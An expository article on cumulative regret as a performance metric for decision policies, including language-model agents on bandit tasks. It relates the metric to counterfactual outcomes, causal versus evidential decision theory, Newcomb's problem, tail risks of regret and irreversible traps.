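# Cumulative regret as a common metric for AI decision policies, and what it assumes about counterfactual outcomes

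## Regret, potential rewards and the two decision theories

Cumulative regret is the total reward that a decision policy gave up over many rounds of choice, relative to a chosen comparator. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take, or with what probability, given what the agent has seen so far. The comparator is an action or policy that the agent could have followed instead. Marinov (2021), in a thesis on online learning, calls cumulative regret the field's standard performance measure, and researchers now also use it to score agents built on language models.

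Regret is the total reward that the comparator would have collected minus the total that the agent did collect. The agent's reward is on record, but the comparator's is not, so computing regret requires an assumption about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Philosophers of rational choice disagree over a similar question, and their disagreement goes back to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

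### The bandit problem

The usual setting for regret is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among fixed actions ("arms") and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that shows each new visitor one headline. The owners want as many clicks as possible, but they never learn whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. In medical trials, the original application, a doctor who gives a patient one drug likewise does not see how that patient would have fared on another.

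Suppose the website has two headlines. Visitors click on headline A with probability 0.6 and on headline B with probability 0.5, rates that are unrealistically high but keep the arithmetic simple. Editors who knew these probabilities would show A to all of the next 1,000 visitors and expect 600 clicks. Editors who don't know them have to try both headlines for a while, and they lose an average of 0.1 clicks for every visitor who sees B. Bandit researchers call this the trade-off between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

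Suppose the editors' policy shows B 80 times and A 920 times. The expected number of clicks is

920 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.5 = 552 + 40 = 592,

which is 8 short of 600. That 8 is the policy's pseudo-regret: the number of rounds times the best arm's mean reward, minus the summed means of the arms chosen. With n for the number of rounds, μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and aₜ for the arm that the policy chose in round t,

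pseudo-regret = n · maxₐ μ(a) − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

When a policy's choices are partly random, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, average the last term over that randomness. They also rearrange the formula into a more convenient form, which multiplies each arm's shortfall against the best arm by the number of times the policy pulled that arm, then adds up the results. For the website, this gives 0.1 × 80 = 8.

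Whether 8 is a good result depends on how regret grows in longer runs. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Editors who tossed a coin for every visitor would lose about 50 clicks in every 1,000 rounds, however long they continued. Editors who learn from the clicks show B less and less often.

### Rewards that nobody saw

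Pseudo-regret uses only averages. An older, more literal measure uses the rewards the arms would have produced in this particular run. It relies on the idea of a potential reward, which is the reward an action would have produced in a given round, whether or not the agent chose it. In the example below, six visitors come to the site, and each of the two upper rows shows the reward one headline would have earned from each visitor.

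| Visitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A would earn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Headline B would earn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Headline shown | B | A | A | B | A | A | |
| Clicks received | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

External regret is the reward of the best single action in hindsight, with the environment's behaviour held as it was, minus the reward obtained. If xₜ(a) is the potential reward of arm a in round t,

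external regret = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a) − Σₜ xₜ(aₜ).

Headline A would have earned 4 clicks from these six visitors, more than B, and the editors got 2, so their external regret is 2. Their pseudo-regret is only 0.2, because they showed B twice and each showing of B earns 0.1 fewer clicks on average than showing A. External regret is larger here because it also includes their bad luck. External regret can also be negative. If the editors had shown B to the second visitor and A to everyone else, they would have got 5 clicks, one more than A would have earned alone, and their external regret would have been −1.

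Luck matters less over 1,000 rounds, but it still matters. If the clicks on the two headlines are independent of each other, the policy with 80 showings of B has an average external regret of about 8, with a standard deviation of about 6 between runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that average external regret is never lower than pseudo-regret. They prefer pseudo-regret where rewards are random, partly because they find it more natural to compare a policy with the arm that is best on average than with the arm that happened to come out ahead. They also prefer it because they can prove tighter bounds on it. Random fluctuations alone are of the order of the square root of n, the number of rounds, so in general no bound on average external regret can be below that order, whereas their bounds on pseudo-regret grow only with the logarithm of n. When n is 1,000, its square root is about 32 and its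 natural logarithm is about 7.

The editors saw six of the twelve potential rewards in the table. To calculate the figure of 4 for headline A, someone has to know what the first and fourth visitors would have done if A had been on the page. In theoretical work, the researcher stipulates the whole table. For example, in *Beyond the Hazard Rate* (2017), a paper on bandit algorithms, an adversary chooses every arm's reward for every round before the game starts, and the learner observes one entry per round.

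Such an adversary is an oblivious environment, meaning its potential rewards do not depend on what the agent does. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate the alternative with a rigged casino, whose owner may set all the machines before opening or reset them during the evening in response to how a gambler plays. In the second case the casino is an adaptive environment, meaning its rewards depend on the agent's past actions. They point out that the meaning of regret becomes ambiguous in such an environment, because if the gambler had stayed at one machine all night, the owner might have set different payouts from the ones in the record. Marinov likewise calls regret a meaningful measure for oblivious adversaries and adds that the adversary is usually adaptive. Policy regret is a variant for adaptive environments in which the comparator's reward accounts for how the environment would have reacted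 to the comparator's earlier actions.

### Seeing and doing

A record of past choices can give a wrong idea of what an action is worth, even when no one is reacting to anyone else. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where doctors choose between two drugs for a chronic disease, and age affects both the doctors' choice and the patients' chances. With a convenient value for the difference between the drugs, the model is as follows.

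In a hypothetical clinic with 100 patients, the better of two drugs would cure the 40 youngest, and the weaker drug would cure only the 20 youngest. The doctors give the better drug to the 20 oldest patients and the weaker drug to the other 80. None of the patients on the better drug recover, while 20 of the 80 on the weaker drug do. Anyone who reads the clinic's files without knowing how the doctors chose would conclude that the weaker drug works and the better one does not.

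The conditional mean, E[Y | a], is the average reward Y among cases in which action a was taken. The interventional mean, E[Y | do(a)], is the average reward when someone sets the action from outside, for example by giving every patient the same drug.

| | Conditional mean E[Y \| a] | Interventional mean E[Y \| do(a)] |
|---|---|---|
| Better drug | 0 | 0.40 |
| Weaker drug | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two columns rank the drugs in opposite order. Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, here age, influences both the action and the result. Let s stand for that factor. As long as s covers everything that the action and the result have in common, and the action does not itself change s, the two averages have almost the same formula:

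E[Y | a] = Σₛ P(s | a) · E[Y | s, a]

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₛ P(s) · E[Y | s, a]

The conditional mean and the interventional mean differ only in their weights. The conditional mean weights each age group by its share among the patients who took the drug, while the interventional mean uses its share among all patients. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the "do" deletes every arrow that points into the action, here the arrow from age to prescription, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Doing this for the clinic requires knowledge from outside its records, because no young patient there ever took the better drug and the 0.40 therefore can't be calculated from them.

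Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing gives conditional means, and doing gives interventional means. Imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case that has already turned out another way. For example, the thirtieth patient in line took the weaker drug and stayed ill, but would have recovered on the better drug. The unseen entries in the headline table are counterfactual outcomes of this kind.

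In the ordinary bandit problem, the conditional and interventional means are the same. The environment draws each round's reward independently of the past, and the policy chooses using only past rounds and perhaps a random number. Nothing influences both the choice and the current reward, so knowing that the editors showed A to a visitor gives no information about what sort of visitor it was. The means are 0.6 and 0.5, whether conditional or interventional. The two kinds of mean can differ once something in the environment has information about the agent's choice before the agent makes it.

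### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem, is an example of this. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

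| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing is better by $1,000. This is an argument from dominance, meaning that one act is better than the other whatever the state of the world. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, and nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1984 Stanford dissertation, describes the puzzle as a conflict between dominance and the principle of maximising conditional expected utility, both of which have strong intuitive appeal.

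Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* raises the question of how to interpret the probability of a state if one performs an act. The two main positions in the field answer this question differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act on whose truth the expected outcome is best. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both in the notation of causal diagrams. For a problem like Newcomb's, where the state s (full or empty) and the act a together settle the payoff u(s, a), their formulas reduce to

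EDT: choose the a that maximises Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s, a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises Σₛ P(s) · u(s, a).

These are the two formulas from the clinic example, with the contents of the box in place of the patient's age. A follower of EDT maximises the conditional mean E[Y | a], and a follower of CDT maximises the interventional mean E[Y | do(a)].

Now let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.99, and given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01. The EDT values are

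- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and a follower of EDT takes one box. For CDT one needs a probability that the million is there which does not depend on the act. Everitt and colleagues use 50%, and the values become

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

so that a follower of CDT takes both. The 50% is only a starting belief, and another number would do as well. Someone who fully expects to two-box, and so thinks the million has only a 1% chance of being there, gets 10,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. The difference is $1,000 at every starting belief.

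The two calculations differ only in how they treat the prediction. A follower of CDT holds it fixed while comparing the acts, because nothing the agent does now can change it. A follower of EDT treats the act as evidence about the prediction. Supposing that one takes one box makes it very likely that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and the estimate should change accordingly. With these sums, one-boxing is the better act by the EDT formula whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is far below 99%.

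Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and the rest gave another answer. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer if two-boxing is rational. Two-boxers answer that the predictor offers better options to people who will choose badly, and that each agent should still make the most of the options it has.

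Newcomb's problem seems to favor EDT, but other cases seem to favor CDT. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten adds 1 unit of utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half the population is infected, and 80% of the infected pet the kitten, compared with 20% of the healthy. Under EDT, petting is worth −7 and abstaining −2, because petting is evidence of infection. Under CDT, petting is worth −4 and abstaining −5, because petting doesn't cause infection. Everitt and colleagues judge that EDT gives the wrong answer here and CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Some defenders of EDT reject the kitten case, arguing that an agent who already feels the urge to pet learns nothing more about whether it is infected by doing so.

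More ordinary situations share the structure of Newcomb's problem, with its perfect predictor and million-dollar prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. In this game, each of two isolated players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. When one player's choice is good evidence of the other's, conditional probabilities favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour not cooperating. Everitt and colleagues add the examples of employers who predict how trustworthy their employees are and parents who predict what their children intend. They note that predictions about an AI system could be much better, since the predictor may have access to its source code.

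In all these cases the agent chooses once, but regret scores a policy over many rounds. A predictor can refill the boxes every day for an agent that follows the same policy, so the rewards depend on the policy. Calculating a comparator's reward then requires an assumption about what the predictor would have done if the agent had followed the comparator. CDT and EDT differ on what a choice leaves fixed. Can their proponents accept the same score for policies in repeated play?

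## The case for cumulative regret as a common metric

In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm's conditional and interventional means are the same, so CDT and EDT assign it the same value. Researchers can therefore calculate a policy's pseudo-regret from the arms' means and a list of the arms it chose, without knowing the agent's beliefs, decision theory or reasoning.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to copy the choices of UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms with a high average reward so far but gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The trained model wrote out its reasoning before each choice. In 98% of these explanations it used a formula that was not UCB's, and it often got the arithmetic wrong. An examiner who marked only the explanations would have failed the model, even though it chose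 the best arm more often than UCB did and its regret was as low or lower.

Regret also adjusts for how much reward is available in the environment. Getting 592 clicks from 1,000 visitors is a good result if the best headline has a click rate of 0.6 (a pseudo-regret of 8), but a poor one if the best headline has a click rate of 0.9 (a pseudo-regret of 308). *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that tests when language models should ask a user for clarification, uses regret for this reason. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, so raw reward is a poor measure of how well the model handled a particular request.

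Within a single environment, ranking policies by lowest expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by highest expected reward, because each policy's expected reward is subtracted from the same number, the best arm's expected total. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on how language models explore, accordingly treats minimizing regret and maximizing reward as equivalent. Anyone who would accept total reward as the score therefore has no reason to reject regret, provided that the best arm's mean doesn't depend on which policy the agent follows.

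A third advantage is that regret includes the losses incurred while learning. Suppose the editors alternate the two headlines for 500 visitors and then show A to everyone else. They settle on the better headline, but showing B 250 times loses them about 25 clicks, compared with 8 for the policy described earlier. A test of only their final choice would miss this loss. In a medical trial, the corresponding loss is the harm to patients who receive the worse treatment.

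### What the standard rates guarantee

The remaining advantage is that researchers can prove limits on regret without assuming anything about which arms are likely to be good. Two such limits are standard. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) describes policies whose expected regret grows with ln T on any fixed problem, where T is the number of rounds, and policies whose expected regret grows roughly with √T even on the worst problem for that T. A rough calculation explains both rates and shows how regret depends on K, the number of arms.

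Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of a worse arm. The error in an average of m rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so an agent needs about 1/Δ² pulls to tell the two arms apart. Each pull of the worse arm costs Δ, and the lesson therefore costs about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. In a longer run, a wrong conclusion would cost more, so the agent has to be surer before it settles. Keeping the chance of a mistake down to about 1/T takes ln T times as many pulls, which gives

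regret on a fixed problem ≈ constant × Σ (ln T)/Δ, with one term for each worse arm.

When the gap is tiny, 1/Δ is enormous, but a tiny gap can't do much damage, because T rounds on the worse arm cost only ΔT. The most expensive gap lies where the two costs are equal. With K arms, all but one of them slightly worse than the best, learning costs about K/Δ. Setting K/Δ = ΔT gives Δ = √(K/T), and the regret is then of the order of

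√(KT).

For two arms and 1,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.045 and √(KT) is about 45. For a million rounds, √(KT) rises to about 1,414, but the loss per round falls from 0.045 to 0.0014. ln T only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8.

The logarithmic rate guarantees that, in the long run on one problem, each extra round adds less and less regret. The size of this bound depends on the gaps, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The √(KT) rate is a weaker guarantee, but it holds whatever the headlines' click rates are, so the editors could calculate it before the site goes live.

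The worst-case rate appeals to people who disagree about which click rates are likely. Evaluating policies by expected reward requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible set of click rates, and two people may have different priors. A limit that holds for every set of click rates also holds for the average over any prior, so both people can accept it as long as they agree that each arm's rewards stay within a fixed range and that the environment draws them independently from round to round.

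### Regret in tests of language models

Researchers who test language models on bandit problems can calculate regret easily because they set each arm's mean reward themselves. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) described slot machines in words to four open models. After each choice, the model learned only whether it had earned a token. In the two-machine game, the machines paid out with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.30. Each model played 500 runs of 25 rounds.

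Lim and colleagues plot regret but don't report its values, which can be calculated from how often each model chose the better machine. Each wrong choice earns 0.35 fewer tokens on average, so the pseudo-regret is 25 × 0.35 × the share of wrong choices. A coin toss is added for comparison.

| Player | Chose the better machine | Pseudo-regret after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 0.9 |
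| Coin toss | 50% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 6.0 |
| Phi-2 | 25.4% | 6.5 |

Three of the four models did worse than a coin flip. Lim and colleagues also compare the models with standard algorithms and conclude that Qwen3-4B easily beat all of them. The best of these algorithms was Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. It chose the best arm 51.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for UCB.

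This comparison is doubtful. The random player in the same table scores 31.8%, although a random choice between two machines is right half the time. A random player would average 32.1% across games with two, three, four and five machines, so the algorithms probably played a harder mix of games than the models. The reward totals are also odd. Qwen3-4B's total of 11,150 is exactly 89.2% of its 12,500 rounds, which suggests that the total is a count of correct choices rather than tokens, since playing the better machine every time would have earned only about 8,125 tokens.

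In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits in games of 50 rounds, then tested them in 64 games of 300 rounds. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations. Others learned by reinforcement, with a reward for a high payout, low regret in the current round, or making the same choice as UCB. The comparison included Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far.

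In the paper's box plots of regret, the trained models are comparable with UCB and Thompson sampling. The paper also gives the following averages for the larger model on arms with normally distributed rewards. The last column shows how many games the player finished without ever choosing the best arm after round 50.

| Player | Reward per round, first 50 rounds | Reward per round, 300 rounds | Chose the best arm, 300 rounds | Abandoned the best arm by round 50 |
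|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Since regret differs from reward only by a constant, the untrained model's average regret over 300 rounds was about 75 higher than UCB's (300 × 0.25). The difference between UCB and the two trained models was about 3, which is too small to mean much over 64 games.

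A more recent test uses contextual bandits, in which the agent gets some information about each case before choosing. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) generated movie recommendation problems with six different reward rules and ran each algorithm with five random seeds. The language models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, average cumulative regret was 36.6 for LinUCB, a version of UCB for such functions, 190.0 for a language model that chose directly, and 256.2 for random choice.

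Language models did better where the reward depended on the meaning of a text. Under one such reward rule, a method that repeatedly asks a language model to estimate the arms' rewards had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. Berdica and colleagues conclude that numerical algorithms that use little compute are often enough, and that a language model is worth the extra compute when the reward requires a judgement about the text.

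They could calculate these regrets only because they had generated the data. They also tested the algorithms on real collections of bank customers' complaints and general questions, and for those tests they report accuracy. Estimating regret outside a simulation requires further assumptions.

Regret is one of several common measures. For their survey, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) selected more than 100 papers from over 300 candidates. They found that papers using language models to improve bandit algorithms mainly report cumulative reward, regret, click-through rates and the precision of the top recommendations. Some also report computing cost or time to convergence. Only a few prove bounds on regret, and those proofs often rely on simplifying assumptions about the environment or the language model.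 The survey recommends putting practical results ahead of proofs, which would mean giving up some of regret's appeal as a measure with provable bounds.

### Runs that never find the good arm

Bandit researchers also object to average regret, because an average can combine many good runs with a few disastrous ones. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a choice of five buttons, one with a success rate of 0.6 and the others with 0.4. They ran 20 games of 500 rounds with their most basic prompt. In more than 60% of the games, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again, which they call a suffix failure. In the remaining games it mostly did well, so hardly any game had regret close to the average.

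That was a 2023 model, and a better prompt largely fixed the problem, but training can bring it back. In the table from *When Greedy Wins*, the untrained model never abandoned the best arm, while the model rewarded for matching UCB did so in 5 of 64 games (7.8%), despite its excellent average. UCB itself did so in 2 of 64 (3.1%), so the difference between UCB and the trained model could easily be chance.

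The formula that the trained model used in its explanations gives a better reason for concern. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average. If t is the current round, N the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, and C a constant, the two bonuses are

UCB: C · √(ln t / N)

trained model: C · √(ln(N + 1) / N).

Under UCB, an arm's bonus grows each round the algorithm doesn't pull it, so the algorithm eventually tries the arm again. The trained model's bonus for an arm changes only when the model pulls that arm, so it may never retry an arm that had a few unlucky results.

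Some large failures are also too rare to have much effect on average regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu discuss a result by Fan and Glynn, who showed that policies optimised for low average regret can have a probability of order 1/T of incurring regret proportional to T. If such a failure adds ΔT to the regret, it raises the average by about ΔT × 1/T = Δ, the same as a single pull of the wrong arm. Simchi-Levi and colleagues compare a designer who looks only at expected regret to an investor who looks only at expected return.

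Defenders of regret have a good reply when failures are common. If a share p of runs gives up on the best arm early, the average regret is at least about pΔT, which grows linearly in T. A policy with sublinear regret therefore cannot fail in this way with constant probability. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) contains a similar proof for agents who learn from each other's choices, and treats sublinear regret as the minimum a bandit algorithm should achieve.

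To account for rarer failures, researchers can study the whole distribution of regret. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi and Zheng (2022) constructed a policy whose worst-case expected regret is of order √(T ln T), and whose chance of a loss proportional to T shrinks exponentially with √T. The policy explores more than UCB at the start and less towards the end.

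This protection worsens average performance, because policies that achieve the logarithmic rate always have the heavier risk. Someone has to decide how much average performance to give up for fewer disasters. Two people can agree that regret is the right quantity and still rank policies differently if one looks at the average and the other at the worst 1% of runs.

### Short games

Rankings can also change with the number of rounds. In *When Greedy Wins*, the greedy algorithm earned as much as UCB in the first 50 rounds, even though it had already abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its games. After 300 rounds, it had earned slightly less than UCB.

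For example, a careful policy might lose 15 units of reward during its first 100 rounds and nothing afterwards. A hasty policy might lose nothing in three quarters of its runs, but in the other quarter settle on an arm that yields 0.2 less reward per round than the best arm. The hasty policy's average regret over T rounds is therefore 0.05 × T.

| Rounds | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
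| 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 300 | 15 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 500 |

A researcher who stops after 100 rounds would recommend the hasty policy, which is the right choice for an agent that will play only 100 rounds. Editors whose headline stays up for an hour, for example, have little time to use what they learn. But the short test doesn't justify conclusions about an agent that will run for months.

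Longer tests are expensive because every round requires a call to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford only 100 rounds and 10 or 20 runs per setting in their main experiments, and they acknowledge that rewards alone could not separate good methods from bad ones at that scale. They therefore counted suffix failures, which are games where the model never chose the best arm in the second half. They also recorded the share of pulls given to the least-used arm, because a model that keeps choosing all the arms about equally often isn't learning either.

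Other researchers have adopted similar checks. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses both, and *DORA Explorer* reports suffix failures alongside reward, regret and the share of best-arm choices. *EVOLvE* (2024) takes the more direct approach of fitting a curve to regret as a function of the number of rounds, which lets readers compare growth rates as well as totals. The curve's values beyond the rounds that were run are still guesses.

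### Adding up different tasks

Regret has the same units as the reward, which makes it hard to combine across the tasks in a benchmark. In the study by Berdica and colleagues, random choice had a regret of 27.6 under one reward rule and 568.2 under another. In a simple sum, the second rule would count about twenty times as much as the first.

The usual remedy is to divide regret by a reference amount. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) divides cumulative regret by the largest regret possible, the amount an agent would get by choosing the worst arm every time, so the result lies between 0 and 1. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) divides each decision's regret by the difference between the best and the worst available action. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, a score of 0 means that a model did as well as the reference planner, and a score of 1 means that it did no better than answering immediately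 without asking anything.

Dividing each task's regret by that task's maximum can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy P has a regret of 10 on a task where the maximum is 100, and 6 on a task where the maximum is 10. Policy Q has 30 and 2. The totals are 16 for P and 32 for Q, so P looks better. After division, P's average is 0.35 and Q's is 0.25, so Q looks better. Both calculations are valid, but the total counts every lost unit of reward equally, while the average counts every task equally.

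Dividing by the worst case also makes the score depend on options that nobody uses. The editors' pseudo-regret of 8 is 0.08 of the maximum of 100. Suppose the website adds a third headline so bad that no one would click on it, and the editors never show it. The maximum rises to 600 and their score improves to 0.013, although every visitor sees the same headline as before. To compare policies across tasks, people therefore have to agree on how much each task should count, which they can't determine from the regrets alone.

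## What regret assumes about rewards that were never received

Regret and reward rank policies in the same order when every policy faces the same comparator total, as in an ordinary bandit problem. To see what happens otherwise, let V(π) be the agent's total under policy π, C(π) the comparator's total when the agent follows π, and R(π) = C(π) − V(π) the regret. For any two policies π and ρ,

R(π) − R(ρ) = [C(π) − C(ρ)] − [V(π) − V(ρ)].

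If the comparator's total reward is the same under both policies, it cancels out when one regret is subtracted from the other, so a researcher can rank the policies without knowing it. When that total varies with the policy, a policy that earns 50 more than another can still have more regret, because its comparator's total may be higher by more than 50.

### A reference that cancels out

Choi, Li and colleagues relied on this cancellation in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which tested how well language models choose whom to consult. In one experiment, ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions that required facts from two passages. Each copy received one of ten passages, eight of which were irrelevant. In each of five rounds, every copy picked a peer, read that peer's latest answer and revised its own. Its reward was half the score of its new answer plus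 half the improvement in score over its previous one.

The researchers compared several ways of picking a peer, including random choice, the model's own judgement, and MACE, a method of theirs that applies LinUCB to features such as how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's. For each method they report its regret minus the regret of random choice. If both regrets use the same reference total G, then

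(G − method's reward) − (G − random's reward) = random's reward − method's reward.

The reported figure no longer includes G, only the rewards that agents received. By this measure, models that used their own judgement did worse than random choice on these questions, and MACE did much better.

G is probably not the same for every method. Choi and colleagues formally define regret against the peer with the highest expected reward in each round. All methods worked through the same questions, but each led to different choices and revised answers, and the peers were revising their answers too. All groups started with an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.19. After five rounds of the learning phase, the score was 0.39 under MACE and 0.28 under the model's own judgement. By then, an agent in the MACE group probably had better-informed peers to consult, so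 the best available peer probably offered a higher expected reward.

Suppose the best peer would bring a reward of 0.50 in one group and 0.30 in another, while the agents earn 0.35 and 0.25. The first group earns more, but its regret is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the second. The published comparison is sound for rewards, but it doesn't establish which method had less regret under the formal definition.

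A simpler experiment in the same paper did measure every agent against the same reference. An agent chose between two peers with fixed success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so the better peer was worth 0.6 per round regardless of the agent's history. A Qwen model had a cumulative regret of 20.0 with an ordinary prompt and 9.9 when a calculator supplied UCB's scores, close to UCB's own 9.8. Ranking these agents by expected reward would give the same order as ranking them by regret.

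### Actions that the agent did not take

External regret requires a defined reward for each action the agent did not take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) decline to define these rewards in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In their setting, an agent faces a sequence of decisions, and the only reward defined for each decision is the one the agent received. They want a theory that also covers agents with limited computing power and environments that contain descriptions of the agent.

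One of their examples offers a choice between a certain 0.6 and the value of a very remote binary digit of π. The digit has a definite value, but probably no real computer could calculate it. Suppose the agent faces a new remote digit each round and always takes the 0.6. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the digit would have paid 1 in half the rounds, 0.4 more than the agent got. Regret against the better option in each round therefore averages 0.2 per round, however long the agent plays. Regret against the best single option is zero in the long run, because always taking the digit would earn only 0.5 on average. Even when untaken actions have definite rewards, whoever measures regret has to decide whether it is fair to judge the agent against them.

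Oesterheld and colleagues replace regret with a test that uses only received rewards. The agent must estimate its reward for each choice, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Competing rules, which they call hypotheses, each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

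In the π example, one hypothesis recommends the 0.6 option and promises a reward of exactly 0.6. The option always gives that reward, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. From some point on, the agent must estimate its reward to be at least 0.6, and because it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. This argument doesn't use the reward the agent would have received from choosing the digit.

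The drawback is that the test applies only in the limit. It can't compare two agents after 1,000 rounds, and both may pass even if one earned far less along the way. A defender of regret can also give up external regret and keep pseudo-regret, which uses only averages.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the headline example, a bad choice loses the editors at most one click and doesn't affect the next visitor. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) discusses environments where one choice can determine everything that follows. He defines regret as the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus that of the agent's policy, and gives an example that he credits to Marcus Hutter.

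The agent has two actions, α and β. In one environment, α leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and β leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses, and it can't go back afterwards. An agent that chooses α with probability p has the following expected regret after m rounds.

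| Policy | α leads to hell | α leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Choose α | m | 0 |
| Choose β | 0 | m |
| Choose α with probability p | pm | (1 − p)m |

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, one of the two regrets is at least m/2, so every policy has linear regret in at least one of the environments. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) similarly states that if the two cases are equally likely, no algorithm can bring expected regret below half the number of rounds.

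*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such irreversible situations traps. When a trap is possible, the only regret bound that holds in every case is useless, so people with different beliefs no longer have a guarantee they can all accept. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that α leads to hell expects a regret of 0.7m from choosing α and 0.3m from choosing β. Someone who puts that chance at 30% expects the reverse, so the two rank the policies in opposite orders.

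A poor choice of comparator can also hide the damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that analyses which assume all errors are recoverable count an agent in hell as a success. All actions there are equally bad, so the agent earns the most it can from then on. After 1,000 rounds, its regret against the best policy from the start is 1,000, but its regret against the best action in each situation it reached is at most 1, from the first choice. Policy regret deals with the general problem of how earlier actions change later rewards.

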